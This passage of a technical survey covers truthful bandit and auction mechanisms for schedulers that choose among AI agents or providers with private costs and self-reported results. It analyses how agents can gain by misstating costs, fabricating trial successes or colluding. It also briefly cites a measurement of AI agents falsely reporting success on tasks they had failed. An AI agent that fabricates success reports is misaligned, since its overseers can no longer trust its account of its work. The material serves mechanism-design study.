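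p(c) − c·x(c) ≥ p(c′) − c·x(c′) and

p(c′) − c′·x(c′) ≥ p(c) − c′·x(c).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (c′ − c)(x(c) − x(c′)) ≥ 0. The agent must therefore win at least as many slots at the lower cost.

Choosing the highest score satisfies this automatically, but some sensible rules don't. In *Truthful Bandit Mechanisms for Repeated Two-stage Ad Auctions*, Li, Liu and colleagues give an example from online advertising, where a higher bid corresponds to a lower cost. The platform shortlists two of three advertisers, gets a precise prediction of how likely the user is to click each one's ad, and runs a second-price auction between them. The first advertiser's predicted click rate is 0.8 with probability 0.5 and almost zero otherwise. The second's is 1 with probability 0.3 and zero otherwise. The third's is always 0.32.

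When all three advertisers bid 1 per click, the shortlist with the highest expected value contains the first two, and the first advertiser wins 70 per cent of the auctions. If she raises her bid to 1.5, the best shortlist becomes the first and the third, because a reliable fallback is now worth more than a second risky option. She then wins only 50 per cent, because the third advertiser is a tougher competitor than the second.

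The platform in this example already knows all the click rates, so better trials would not help. Li and colleagues instead replace the best shortlist with one chosen by a simpler rule, which ranks advertisers by bid multiplied by a score based only on click rates. This rule is truthful and guarantees at least 32 per cent of the best possible value. Their explore-then-commit mechanism combines this rule with trials that ignore the bids. A scheduler that picks teams of agents, or shortlists agents before a final choice, could face the same problem.

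**Fixed trial payments.** Suppose the scheduler pays agents their stated costs during the trials. A will lose the commit phase anyway, so it states a cost of 1 and makes 21 units of profit on its 30 trials. C does the same and makes 24. Both scores fall below zero, which leaves B without a serious rival and raises its critical payment from 0.20 to 0.60. The scheduler pays 364 units more over the commit phase, although only the trial payments were badly designed.

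Suppose the averages are frozen and B is unlucky, succeeding in 14 of its 30 trials, while A's average is 0.70. If B reports its true cost, its score is about 0.37 and it loses to A's 0.40. If it reports a cost of zero, it wins but is paid 0.07 a slot, which is 0.03 less than its true cost. B would lose about 30 units over the commit phase, so it has no reason to understate its cost.

If the scheduler instead keeps updating its averages and recalculates the payment each round, B still loses money at first, but every slot it wins improves its record. If it succeeds at its true rate of 0.60, its average is back to 0.50 after ten slots, and the payment then covers its cost. By the end of the run, B has gained about 77 units by lying. The scheduler also benefits in this case, because B is the better agent. But an agent that wrongly believed its trials had been unlucky would have the same reason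 to lie. Chen and colleagues also study a rule that freezes the payments but keeps learning whom to choose, and they show only that it is approximately truthful.

The fixed tie-breaking rule matters least, because an honest agent that wins a tie is paid exactly its cost and so is no better off winning than losing. It matters far more that the scheduler observes the trial results itself and that agents don't manipulate them, because everything above assumes both.

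### When stated costs decide who gets a trial

Trials that ignore stated costs waste rounds on agents that are too expensive to win. Dropping those agents early to save rounds can break the separation between trials and stated costs without anyone noticing.

Suppose the scheduler gives each of the three agents 10 trials, then drops any agent whose score is more than 0.15 behind the leader's. Each remaining agent gets 20 more trials. The scheduler then freezes the averages and runs the commit phase among these agents with critical payments. If everyone is honest, only C drops out, and B wins. But if A states a cost of 0.04, its score rises to 0.66. B's 0.50 is now 0.16 behind, so the scheduler drops B as well. With no rivals left, A receives 0.70 and earns 0.40 per slot, whereas honesty would have earned it nothing.

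The scheduler has miscalculated the critical payment here. A would have lost to B if it had stated any cost above 0.20, so it should receive at most 0.20. But to calculate this, the scheduler would have to know how B would have performed in the 20 trials it never got. B's first 10 trials are enough to predict this when averages are exact but not when they are noisy, and A's report has determined which data the scheduler has.

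*Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Patra, Damle and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that uses a lottery to get around this pricing problem. The mechanism chooses among language-model providers that each state a private cost. It usually leaves a provider's stated cost unchanged and pays that amount per job. With a small probability μ, it raises the stated cost to a random figure between the original and the maximum. For every job the provider still wins, it then receives a bonus equal to the gap between its original figure and the maximum, divided by μ. Because the lottery occasionally shows what happens at a higher stated cost, the mechanism never has to calculate it. If the allocation rule is monotone, the payments are on average exactly those that make honesty optimal.

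Whether truth is the best report therefore depends on the allocation rule, which works in stages. In each stage, the algorithm cycles through the active providers in a fixed order and tests those whose quality it hasn't yet estimated precisely enough. When all the estimates are precise enough, it removes providers whose score, after a deduction based on their stated cost, is too far below the best. The next stage requires more precise estimates of the remaining providers' quality.

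The proof that this rule is monotone relies on the claim that the quality estimates don't depend on the stated costs, because the testing order doesn't. Chen and colleagues identify a gap in this argument. The order is fixed, but the algorithm tests only providers in the active set, and from the second stage onwards it uses stated costs to decide who is in that set, so stated costs do influence the data.

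A later step in the proof also wrongly claims that when one provider lowers its stated cost, every provider that was active before stays active. A lower stated cost can raise the leading score, which the others have to stay close to, so a rival can drop out. This happened to B when A stated 0.04.

The mechanism might still be truthful, or nearly so, even though the proof is flawed. But a provider that states a low cost could stay in the active set long enough to have an unlucky test that it would have avoided by stating a higher cost. If it won fewer jobs later as a result, the rule would not be monotone. The simulations by Patra and colleagues don't settle whether the mechanism is truthful, because they draw the providers' bids from fixed distributions and measure regret and revenue, without looking for profitable lies.

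Patra and colleagues don't appear to have replied. Their preprint hasn't been revised since it was posted in February 2026. Their conference version, published that May, also presents the mechanism as truthful, but it came out two months before Chen and colleagues' paper. The mechanism's truthfulness is unproven until someone repairs the proof. The simplest repair would be to test every provider regardless of its stated cost, but this would bring back the expense that dropping providers was meant to avoid.

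### Agents that don't know their own costs

Chen and colleagues assume that each producer knows its cost before the first round, but an AI agent's operator may have little idea how much compute an unfamiliar kind of job will take. Explore-then-commit can accommodate this fairly easily because the trial phase doesn't use stated costs. The scheduler could wait to ask for them until round 91, when each agent has had 30 rounds of experience. The proof still applies because it holds for any fixed set of trial results.

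*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) goes further by letting providers submit a new bid before every query. The platform scores each answer and estimates each provider's average quality. It excludes a provider only when the scores show with reasonable confidence that its quality is below the user's minimum. Any remaining provider that has served too few queries gets extra ones regardless of its bid, for a fixed payment equal to the highest possible cost. The threshold for "too few" rises slowly over time, so exploration never stops completely.

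The platform auctions the other queries. It adjusts the bids to favour providers with less experience, and the lowest adjusted bid wins. The winner receives a critical payment that doesn't depend on its own bid. Rontogiannis and colleagues show that, under these rules, bidding their current cost estimate is an equilibrium strategy for providers that don't know their rivals' costs and quality or how many queries are still to come.

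This guarantee is weaker than Theorem 2, under which honesty is optimal whatever the other agents do. An equilibrium guarantees only that honesty is the best response when the others are honest too. The platform is also not fully separated, because winning an auction gives a provider experience and adds to its quality record, which both affect how the platform treats it later. But the test for exclusion uses only measured quality, unlike the active set in Patra and colleagues' algorithm, so a provider cannot get a rival excluded just by bidding low.

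## Is separating exploration from exploitation necessary, and what does it cost?

With the right payments, trials that ignore agents' reports are enough to make honesty optimal. Babaioff and colleagues proved that such trials are also necessary when there are two agents, the scheduler makes no random choices, and honesty has to be optimal however the results turn out. They also proved that separating these trials from exploitation slows learning considerably. Other mechanisms learn faster, each by relaxing a different one of these requirements.

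### What the theorem requires

In the advertising auction, each agent bids once, before the first round, by stating how much a success, meaning a click, is worth to it. A higher bid makes an agent more likely to win, so it corresponds to a lower stated cost. The scheduler assigns one slot per round, observes whether the winner succeeds, and charges the agents after the last round.

Picture a table of results with a row for each agent and a column for each round, where each entry records whether that agent would succeed if it got that slot. The scheduler sees only one entry per column, because it observes only the agent it chose. The theorem uses three definitions:

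- A round is influential if, for some set of bids, changing the result observed in that round would change who gets a later slot.
- A rule is exploration-separated if bids never affect who gets an influential round.
- A rule is pointwise monotone if an agent that wins a round would still win it after raising its bid, with the table and the other bids unchanged.

Explore-then-commit meets both conditions. In the running example, only the 90 trial rounds are influential, and a fixed plan assigns them. UCB is not exploration-separated, because almost every result changes a score that affects later choices, and the assignment of almost every round depends partly on bids.

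UCB isn't pointwise monotone either. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) gives an example with two agents and two rounds. Either agent would fail if chosen in the first round and succeed if chosen in the second. Whoever is chosen first gets a bad record, so an agent may do better to bid low, lose the first round and be chosen in the second.

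Theorem 1.3 of Babaioff and colleagues states that, for two agents, payments that make a rule truthful exist if and only if the rule is pointwise monotone and exploration-separated. It doesn't matter whether the scheduler is trying to maximize surplus, revenue or anything else. The theorem does make several assumptions:

- The rule is deterministic.
- Honest agents never lose by taking part, and the scheduler charges agents but never pays them.
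- Multiplying every bid by the same number changes nothing, so the choice of currency is irrelevant.
- Each allocation holds over a small range of bids. This excludes odd rules under which a round is influential only when two bids are exactly equal.

### The missing result

To make honesty optimal, the scheduler has to charge each agent, for every success, the lowest bid that would still have won it. If S(x) is the number of successes an agent would have had by bidding x, an agent that bids b should pay

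b × S(b) − ∫₀ᵇ S(x) dx.

Economists have long known this formula, and they know that no other payment works under these assumptions. But the formula is difficult to use because S(x) describes runs that never took place.

Suppose that agents X and Y compete for two rounds. Y's bid is fixed, and X would succeed in both rounds. The scheduler uses an adaptive rule that makes it harder for X to win round 2 if Y has just succeeded:

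| X's bid | Who gets round 1 | Who gets round 2 if Y would succeed in round 1 | Who gets round 2 if Y would fail in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 to 4 | Y | Y | X |
| 4 to 6 | Y | X | X |
| Above 6 | X | X | X |

X never loses a round by bidding more, so the rule is pointwise monotone for X. If X bids 8, it wins both rounds. It should pay 6 for round 1, and for round 2 it should pay 2 if Y would have failed in round 1 or 4 if Y would have succeeded. The correct total is therefore 8 or 10, but the scheduler can't determine which, because X had the slot in round 1 and there is no record of what Y would have done.

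No fixed charge solves this. Suppose the scheduler always charges 10 for winning both rounds. If a success is worth 7 to X, X earns 14 − 10 = 4 by bidding honestly. When Y would have failed, X could instead bid 5, lose round 1, win round 2 at a price of 2, and earn 5. Now suppose the charge is always 8. If a success is worth 5 to X and Y would succeed, an honest X wins only round 2, at a price of 4, and earns 1. By bidding 7, X would win both rounds and earn 10 − 8 = 2. Any charge between 8 and 10 also makes some lie profitable.

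The scheduler can fix the problem in two ways. It can give round 1 to Y regardless of the bids, so that it always sees Y's result, or it can ignore the result of round 1 when it assigns round 2, so that the missing entry no longer matters. Exploration separation therefore requires that bids not affect round 1 if that round is influential.

The general proof works similarly. Suppose that bids affect who gets some influential round, and that agent 1 can take it from agent 2 by bidding more. If two tables differ only in whether agent 2 would have succeeded in that round, the scheduler observes the same results under both when agent 1 makes the higher bid, so it has to charge the same amount. But over some range of lower bids, agent 2 keeps the round, and its result changes what agent 1 wins later. Pointwise monotonicity ensures that these changes all go in the same direction, so they can't cancel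 out and the two tables require different payments. A similar comparison shows that truthfulness also requires pointwise monotonicity.

X doesn't know what Y would have done either. A charge of 9 would make honesty best on average if everyone knew that Y succeeds half the time, but the scheduler is still learning Y's success rate. Babaioff and colleagues show that suitable payments exist even when the rates are unknown, if honesty only has to be best on average over the results. These payments are only of theoretical interest, because an agent's charge can reach its bid multiplied by (4k)^T, where k is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds. With three agents and ten rounds, that is about 62 billion times the bid.

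The theorem covers agents that pay for slots. It doesn't strictly apply to a scheduler that reimburses private costs, because such a scheduler pays the agents, and a rule that subtracts costs from success rates can make different choices when every cost doubles. But the missing result causes the same problem for this scheduler. In the earlier example, when A got B dropped after ten trials, the correct payment depended on 20 trials that B never had.

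### More than two agents

With three or more agents, the exact condition is weaker. If a round's result can affect an agent's later slots, that agent must not be able to change who gets the round by raising its bid. Other agents may still do so. For example, C could raise its bid to take a round from A if the result would affect only how A and B share later slots.

A rule might still be truthful without being fully separated. Babaioff and colleagues exclude this possibility by also assuming that one agent's bid never moves a slot between two others. Any truthful rule that satisfies this and the earlier assumptions must be exploration-separated, however many agents there are. The paper leaves open whether a truthful rule could learn faster without the added assumption.

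### How much slower is learning?

Under an exploration-separated rule, the scheduler can use only what it learns in rounds that ignore the bids. Suppose there are M such rounds and two agents. Detecting a difference of ε between their success rates takes about 1/ε² observations, so the scheduler will often miss differences smaller than about 1/√M. Choosing the wrong agent for the rest of the run can then add about T/√M to the regret. The M rounds also add substantial regret when one agent values success half as much as the other, because the allocation in those rounds can't depend on the bids that reveal this. Explore-then-commit balances the same two sources of regret, and in both cases the best choice of M gives regret of order T^(2/3).

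With k agents, any deterministic exploration-separated rule has worst-case regret of at least order k^(1/3) T^(2/3) (Theorem 1.6). A simple explore-then-commit mechanism with free trials and a second-price charge matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

Without the truthfulness requirement, regret is about √T, or 1,000 units over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 with the requirement. The ratio between the two grows only as T^(1/6). Over 1,000 rounds, regret is about 32 units without the requirement and 100 with it. The added regret therefore matters most to a scheduler that faces the same agents for a very long time.

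Separating exploration from exploitation also adds regret when one agent is clearly better. If the best agent leads by a fixed margin, UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. An exploration-separated rule that achieves the T^(2/3) rate in the worst case still has regret of nearly that order here, because it can't end its trials early. When a run grows from one million rounds to ten million, T^(2/3) increases 4.6-fold, while log T increases by about a sixth. Shorter trials would reduce this regret but increase it when the agents are close in quality.

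The loss in revenue is similar. As Babaioff and colleagues report, Devanur and Kakade independently studied the same auction in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2009), but aimed to maximize revenue. They measured the shortfall from the second-price payments that the auctioneer could collect if it already knew every click rate. With two agents, the shortfall is at least of order T^(2/3) for any deterministic mechanism that is truthful, even if only with high probability. Their mechanism matches this rate and is almost identical to the two-phase one, except that agents may submit a new bid every round.

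### Randomly lowering bids

A scheduler can occasionally produce the missing result at random. The mechanism of Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins applies the principle of Patra and colleagues' lottery to bids. With a small probability μ, the scheduler replaces an agent's bid with a random lower one. Each agent pays its original bid for every success, and an agent whose bid was lowered gets a rebate of 1/μ times that payment.

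If X bids 8 in the example above, it usually wins both rounds and pays 16. Occasionally the scheduler lowers X's bid, say to 5, so Y gets round 1 and reveals its result. When μ is small, the rebate averages about 8 if Y would have failed and about 6 if Y would have succeeded. X therefore pays an average of about 8 in the first case and 10 in the second, as it should, although in most runs the scheduler never learns which case applies.

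For honesty to be optimal for every table of results, the allocation rule only has to ensure that an agent never gets fewer total successes by raising its bid, whatever the table. This condition is weaker than pointwise monotonicity, but UCB still fails it, as the two-round example shows, so the researchers designed a replacement called NewCB. Agents take turns in a fixed order, and NewCB drops an agent when its best plausible value falls below another agent's worst plausible value. The dropped agent's turns go to one of the remaining agents, but NewCB does not use the results of those extra turns to update its estimates.

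Bids affect which agents NewCB drops, and that dependence caused the gap in Patra and colleagues' proof. NewCB avoids the problem because each agent's turns come at the same times regardless of the bids. A bid can change how long an agent's record lasts, but not which results it contains up to any given round.

With μ set to 1/T, regret stays close to √T. Honesty is then optimal for every table of results, but only on average over the scheduler's own random draws. This guarantee is better than one that averages over the results, because the scheduler controls the draws and knows their probabilities.

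In practice, the lottery may still be a weak incentive to bid honestly. When the scheduler leaves its bid alone, an honest agent pays exactly what its successes are worth, so all its profit comes from the rare rebate. With a million rounds and μ at one in a million, an agent that bids 1 and still succeeds 500,000 times after its bid is lowered receives about 500 billion units. Few schedulers could afford that rebate, and an agent that ignores such a remote chance would prefer to bid below its value.

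A larger μ makes the rebates smaller but more frequent. At μ = 0.01, an agent receives at most 99 times the total value of its successes, and the random bids reduce the surplus by at most about half a per cent of the best possible. But a loss of half a per cent in every round soon adds up to more than √T. Wilkens and Sivan later proved that no general method of this kind can achieve a better trade-off between payment size and lost surplus.

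### Freezing prices while choices keep improving

Chen and colleagues propose a compromise, frozen-payment UCB, for when agents' costs are private. Like their truthful explore-then-commit mechanism, it begins with a short trial phase that ignores stated costs. The scheduler then freezes the estimates it uses for payments but continues to choose agents by UCB and learn from every result. With a trial phase of about √T rounds, regret under honest reports is close to that of ordinary UCB.

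Under frozen-payment UCB, an agent can gain by lying because prices and choices depend on different data. Suppose A succeeds in 23 of its 30 trials and B in 16, although their true rates are 0.70 and 0.60. A's critical payment is then 23/30 − (16/30 − 0.10) = 0.33, which is 0.03 more than its cost of 0.30. Under explore-then-commit, an honest A would win every later slot, because the same estimates determine both the price and the choice. Under frozen-payment UCB, later estimates gradually favor B, so B gets most of the slots if A is honest. If A instead states a cost of 0.15, it keeps most of them at the same price. It earns 0.03 per slot, and each slot it takes from B reduces surplus by 0.10.

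Chen and colleagues bound the gain from such lies at T^(3/4) over the whole run, or T^(−1/4) per round, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, the bound is about 0.03 per round, roughly a third of the 0.10 per slot that B earned by winning honestly. The total is about 32,000, which is more than the 10,000 units of regret that explore-then-commit would incur. These are upper limits, so most agents would gain less.

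The bound requires that, when the agent in question is honest, the best choice for every type of job beats the next best by a margin of at least about T^(−3/8), or 0.006 for a million rounds before constants. With a smaller margin, UCB makes too many mistakes when the agent is honest, and the agent might gain by steering it. An honest agent may also take a loss in some rounds, because the frozen price may be below its cost when UCB chooses it.

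Longer trials make the prices more accurate but increase regret. Chen and colleagues prove that any mechanism with frozen payments faces this trade-off, and that if its regret is about √T, an agent can in some cases gain about T^(3/4) by lying. This lower bound assumes that the agent chooses its report after seeing the trial results. An agent that has to report first can't tell whether the pricing error will favour it, so it may gain less. If the trials last about T^(2/3) rounds, the bounds on regret and on the gain from lying both become T^(2/3). Explore-then-commit has regret of the same order and leaves agents nothing to gain by lying, so frozen payments are mainly useful with short trials.

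The researchers simulated three producers and three types of job. After a million rounds, regret averaged 528 under frozen-payment UCB and 5,235 under explore-then-commit, both with honest reports. They then searched for profitable misreports on a grid of costs spaced 0.1 apart and measured regret again. At a million rounds, regret under frozen-payment UCB rose only from 528 to 531. At 50,000 rounds, it rose from 370 to 805, compared with 712 for explore-then-commit, but the 805 has a standard error of 324.

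These results suggest that lies do little harm in long runs, but they are weaker evidence about whether agents would lie, because the experiment reports the scheduler's regret but not the agents' gains. The grid is also fairly coarse. In the example above, A could profit from a pricing error of 0.13 by shading its cost by just over 0.10, but many useful lies would be smaller than one step of the grid.

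### Ignoring small differences

*A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) presents a deterministic form of explore-then-commit in which honesty is optimal for every table of results. Its logarithmic regret is consistent with the lower bound because the paper defines regret differently. The planner chooses a tolerance Δ, and losses from choosing an agent within Δ of the best are not counted.

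The number of trial rounds is 8k v² log T / Δ², where v is the highest possible value of a success. For a fixed Δ, this grows only logarithmically with T, and so does the redefined regret. Ordinary regret can still grow almost in proportion to T when two agents are so close that the trials can rank them wrongly. The lower bound on regret under a fixed margin applies only to rules whose worst-case regret grows more slowly than this, so the two results are compatible.

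Padmanabhan and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that the gap between real agents rarely shrinks as T grows, whereas the T^(2/3) proof relies on gaps that do. They describe the worst case fairly, but the √T figure for UCB is a worst case of the same kind. They are also mistaken in claiming that even UCB would have linear regret if the gap were 1/T, because choosing an agent that is 1/T worse in all T rounds gives a total regret of only 1.

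A logarithmic rate can also have a large constant. With three agents, values of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires about 33,000 trial rounds in a run of a million, more than the usual T^(2/3) rule would use. In a run of 1,000, it requires about 16,600 trial rounds, so the run would end before the trials did. With a tolerance of 0.01, even a million rounds would be too few to complete the trials. The mechanism therefore suits a planner with a very long run and a large tolerance.

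### When users report what they need

Separation isn't always necessary when the reports come from the people the scheduler serves. Hu and Duan (2025), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Linear Bandit Games with Private Contexts*, study a setting without payments in which users arrive one at a time, describe themselves, receive one of several options and leave. For example, a patient in a clinical trial might hide a history of allergies to avoid a less established treatment. Each user wants only the best expected result for herself, while the system is also meant to learn for the benefit of later users.

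UCB fails here too, because a user who can see the system's rule can work out which description will get her the option that currently looks best. If enough users do this, the system may never learn which option suits people like them. In the worst case, its regret is linear, meaning the average loss per user never shrinks. Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best given the data so far, can fail in the same way.

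Explore-then-commit is truthful in this setting, with regret of order T^(2/3). Hu and Duan attribute this truthfulness to decisions that don't depend on what users report, but that is the case only in the trial phase. In the commit phase, the system picks the option with the best estimated result for the reported description, and honesty is optimal because the user wants the same thing as the system. During the trials, lying neither helps nor hurts the user, but a careless description would corrupt the estimates. The method therefore relies on indifferent users choosing to be accurate.

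Hu and Duan's own mechanism keeps learning throughout. Before each user arrives, it calculates the probabilities that Thompson sampling would give each option for each possible description. It then makes the smallest changes to these probabilities that leave no user preferring those for another description. If one group of users would gain by posing as another, the mechanism can give both groups the same mixture of options. These conflicts matter less as the estimates improve, and Hu and Duan prove that regret grows only logarithmically with T.

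The mechanism requires a known, finite list of possible descriptions, and the system and its users must share the same prior beliefs about the options. It also requires each user to care about only a single round. A user that came back every day might accept a worse option now to influence what the system learns, and the constraints don't prevent that.

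## What happens when agents control the trial results?

Chen and colleagues' truthful mechanism requires the scheduler to measure the trial results itself. If the agents report those results instead, the mechanism no longer guarantees truthfulness, even though the trial plan still ignores all their reports.

In the three-agent example, C succeeds in 15 of its 30 trials. If it reports 30 successes while A and B stay honest, its frozen average becomes 1.00. The scheduler subtracts C's honestly stated cost of 0.20, which leaves a score of 0.80. B scores 0.50, so C wins every commit round. C's critical payment is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 per slot and its cost is 0.20, so it earns 273 units over 910 slots. Each slot yields 0.20 less surplus than B would have produced, a total loss of 182 units. The scheduler pays 455 units for about 455 successes, so it gains nothing from the commit phase.

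C could also win with a smaller lie. It beats B with 22 reported successes, so it needs only seven false ones. Each additional false success raises C's payment by 1/30 per slot, or about 30 units over the commit phase, because an agent's trial average, unlike its stated cost, enters its own payment one for one.

If all three agents report perfect trials, their scores become 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80, and B wins at its usual price of 0.20. The scheduler now has no information about quality, so it buys from the cheapest agent, which is the best one here only by luck.

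Separating trials from commitment can't help, because the trial reports decide the commit phase. A scheduler that can measure results later can partly remedy the problem by paying the winner each round's measured result minus the best rival's score. C would then average 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 for work that costs it 0.20, and would lose 182 units by lying. An honest B would still average 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, but it would bear more risk, since it would owe the scheduler 0.40 every time it failed. If the agents control the results throughout, the scheduler needs a different kind of mechanism.

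### Agents that keep part of what they earn

In Braverman and colleagues' model, the agents are the arms. The chosen agent receives a private reward and keeps whatever it doesn't pass on to the scheduler, called the principal.

Many learning algorithms that have low regret even when an adversary picks the rewards do badly when arms can keep part of what they receive. EXP3, a well-known example, chooses arms at random, favouring those that have passed on more reward. Suppose one arm always receives 1 and the other always receives 0.8. If they compete, the first passes on slightly more than 0.8, wins nearly every round and keeps about 0.2, while the second earns nothing. If neither passes on anything, their results look the same to EXP3, so it splits the rounds about evenly. The arms then average 0.5 and 0.4 per round, and the principal gets nothing.

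Such an arrangement lasts only if the arms have little to gain by cheating. When arms can see each other's payments, each can pay nothing until the other pays something, and pay everything from then on. Suppose two arms both always receive 1. If one breaks the agreement, the other soon hands over its full reward, so the cheater can profit only in rounds where the algorithm picks it even though it pays less. Every such round adds to the algorithm's regret, which is low by assumption, so the same low regret that makes the algorithm good at learning also discourages arms from breaking the agreement.

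Arms that see only which arm is chosen each round can also collude. They aim for equal shares of the rounds, and an arm that has fallen behind gives the principal a tiny amount to be chosen more often. If the principal's algorithm has regret near √T, the principal collects at most about T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 32,000 units in a million rounds. With K arms, the scheme works if the best arm's average exceeds the second-best arm's by at most 1/K of the best arm's average.

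These results show that a bad approximate equilibrium exists, but not that agents would find it. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether the same algorithms also have equilibria that are better for the principal. The theorem doesn't cover explore-then-commit, which doesn't have low regret against an adversary, because the adversary could make an arm give high rewards in the trials and low ones afterward. But strategic arms would do the same, because once a plain explore-then-commit rule has chosen an arm for good, that arm has no reason to pass on any reward.

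Braverman and colleagues' own mechanism makes the commitment conditional:

1. Choose each arm once and ask it to pay an amount equal to its average reward.
2. Tell the highest payer the second-highest payment, w′. Keep choosing this arm as long as it pays w′ every round, and drop it at once if it pays anything else. If it complies to the end, give it one free round, in which it keeps everything.
3. Give each of the other arms one free round.
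4. Give each arm about u + ln w further free rounds, where w is what it paid in step 1 and u is a constant fixed in advance.

In step 2, an arm with a true average of μ gains μ − w′ per round if w′ is below μ and can walk away if w′ is above μ. As in a second-price auction, it can't profit there by overstating its average. But it does have to make the payment in step 1, so without step 4 it would want to understate its average. The extra free rounds are worth μ × (u + ln w) to the arm and the first payment costs it w, so its net gain from the two is largest when w = μ. This is a logarithmic scoring rule with slots as the reward, and it requires few extra rounds. If the lowest average among the arms is 0.1, then u is 3.3, and an honest arm with an average of 0.5 gets 2.6 extra free rounds on average.

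Each arm now has a dominant strategy, which includes stating its true average at the start. The principal collects roughly the second-highest average per round, or 0.8 in the example. No truthful mechanism can guarantee the second-highest average plus any fixed fraction of the gap between the best two arms. The arms must know their own averages and be able to pay more in a round than they received in it. If they don't know their averages, the principal can first give them about T^(2/3) free rounds to learn them, but then honesty is only approximately optimal.

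The principal never checks a result in this mechanism. It asks arms to hand over the value itself, so an arm that overstates its average has to back up the claim with payments or lose its place. The mechanism therefore suits agents that earn something they can transfer, such as credits from their own customers. It does little about an agent that produces only a claim to have finished the job.

### Agents that can only hide success

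Some agents can understate their results but not overstate them. For example, an e-commerce platform can conceal a sale but cannot fabricate one. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* studies this case, in which no arm can report more than it received.

Under this restriction, the principal loses about T^(2/3) with Braverman and colleagues' approach, because that approach uses trials of a fixed length. An arm that knows it will get N trials whatever it reports can keep N rounds' worth of reward, so the bonus for honesty has to grow with N. The newer mechanism lets the arms take turns and drops any arm whose reported average has clearly fallen behind the leader's. An arm that withholds its rewards is dropped sooner, so a smaller bonus is enough.

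The principal pays the bonuses at the end of the run. The last remaining arm gets back roughly the difference between what it handed over and what it would have handed over at the second-best arm's average, provided it keeps handing over at least about that average after the others have gone. Each dropped arm gets about 16 ln T divided by the gap between its average and the leader's, so it earns more by reporting higher results. With these bonuses, full disclosure is a dominant strategy at every point in the run. The principal's regret, including the bonuses and measured against the second-best average, is about √(KT log T).

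With stated costs, dropping agents early based on their reports endangered truthfulness. Here, bonuses supply the incentive to be truthful, and dropping agents early reduces the bonuses required. The bonuses are still too large for short runs. An arm that finishes 0.1 behind the leader would receive about 1,100 units in a run of 1,000 rounds, more than the whole run could produce. In a run of a million rounds, it would receive about 2,200.

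This model does not cover C's lie, because C invents successes. It also does not cover the false closing claims that Advani measured, in which agents reported success on tasks they had failed.

### A limited supply of false successes

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies agents that can inflate their results, each with a fixed budget for the whole run. For example, a restaurant that wants a website to recommend it can offer some diners a discount to improve their reviews, but can't afford to do it for everyone. The agents care only about how often the algorithm chooses them.

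Three standard algorithms limit the effect of inflated results fairly well: UCB, Thompson sampling, and ε-greedy, which usually picks the agent with the best average but sometimes explores at random. Their regret is at most of order B or K ln T, whichever is larger, where B is the total budget of all the agents except the best. Regret stays limited because an agent that adds b units to its results raises its average by only b/n after n uses, so the inflation matters less the more often the algorithm picks that agent. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly in line with the budget.

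Under UCB, an agent's dominant strategy is to spend its whole budget the first time the algorithm picks it. If results can't exceed 1, the agent reports 1 every time until the budget runs out. Feng and colleagues couldn't establish whether the same strategy is an equilibrium under the other two algorithms.

Explore-then-commit stops updating its estimates after the trials, so C's seven false successes win it all 910 commit slots. If the scheduler kept updating C's average with true results, those seven would raise it by less than C's 0.20 disadvantage once C had used the slot more than 35 times. The difference grows in longer runs. With about T^(2/3) trials per agent, a weaker agent needs on the order of T^(2/3) false successes to overtake the best one, and the scheduler can then lose an amount proportional to T. UCB would lose only about T^(2/3) to the same number of false successes. Freezing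 the estimates protects a scheduler against misstated costs, but it also lets a little tampering do much more damage.

UCB's advantage depends on agents having a limited supply of false results. An agent that can fake a result just by writing "success" has no such limit, and if the budget B grows in proportion to T, the bound allows regret to do the same. Random audits could create something like a budget if the scheduler excluded agents it caught faking results.

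The agents in this model also cannot change each other's results. Feng and colleagues contrast this model with earlier work on attackers who can also spoil the best arm's results. Such an attacker needs a budget of only about ln T to cause regret proportional to T against UCB or ε-greedy. Agents that share files or a test environment might be able to spoil each other's results in this way.

### Reporting one's own experience

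C gains from reporting false successes because the scheduler's goal is to get successes, and it rewards C for them. The incentive is different when a good result benefits the agent itself. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes a cloud provider that assigns service levels to customers on a shared cluster. A customer doesn't know how much a service level will benefit it before trying it, and even then the benefit varies with traffic and machine failures. After each round, the customer reports how much it benefited, and the provider can't check this.

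The mechanism imitates the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the allocation with the highest total value and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. With a single slot, VCG is a second-price auction.

Suppose a slot is worth 0.40 to A, 0.50 to B and 0.30 to C on average, and the scheduler already knows the values for A and B. If C reports a benefit of 1.00 after every trial, it wins the slot and pays 0.50 for something worth 0.30, losing 0.20 per round. C's reports affect its price only by affecting whether it gets the slot, so exaggeration no longer raises its income as it did when the scheduler was buying successes.

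VCG-Learn, their algorithm, applies this idea when the scheduler has to learn the values from the agents' reports. It divides the run into blocks, called brackets, each of which has two parts:

1. For K rounds, the scheduler gives every agent each possible allocation at least once, free of charge, and collects reports. With three agents and one slot, K is 3.
2. For the next (5/6) × K × √q rounds, rounded down, where q is the number of the bracket, it picks the allocation with the highest estimated total value and charges estimated VCG prices.

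The first and hundredth brackets each have three exploration rounds, but the first has two other rounds and the hundredth has 25. Exploration takes up about 19 per cent of the first 1,000 rounds and 2 per cent of the first million. The scheduler doesn't have to know the length of the run in advance.

The explore-then-commit variant of VCG-Learn estimates values only from reports made in the exploration rounds. Each commitment lasts until the next bracket, when new exploration data can change it. The optimistic variant uses reports from every round.

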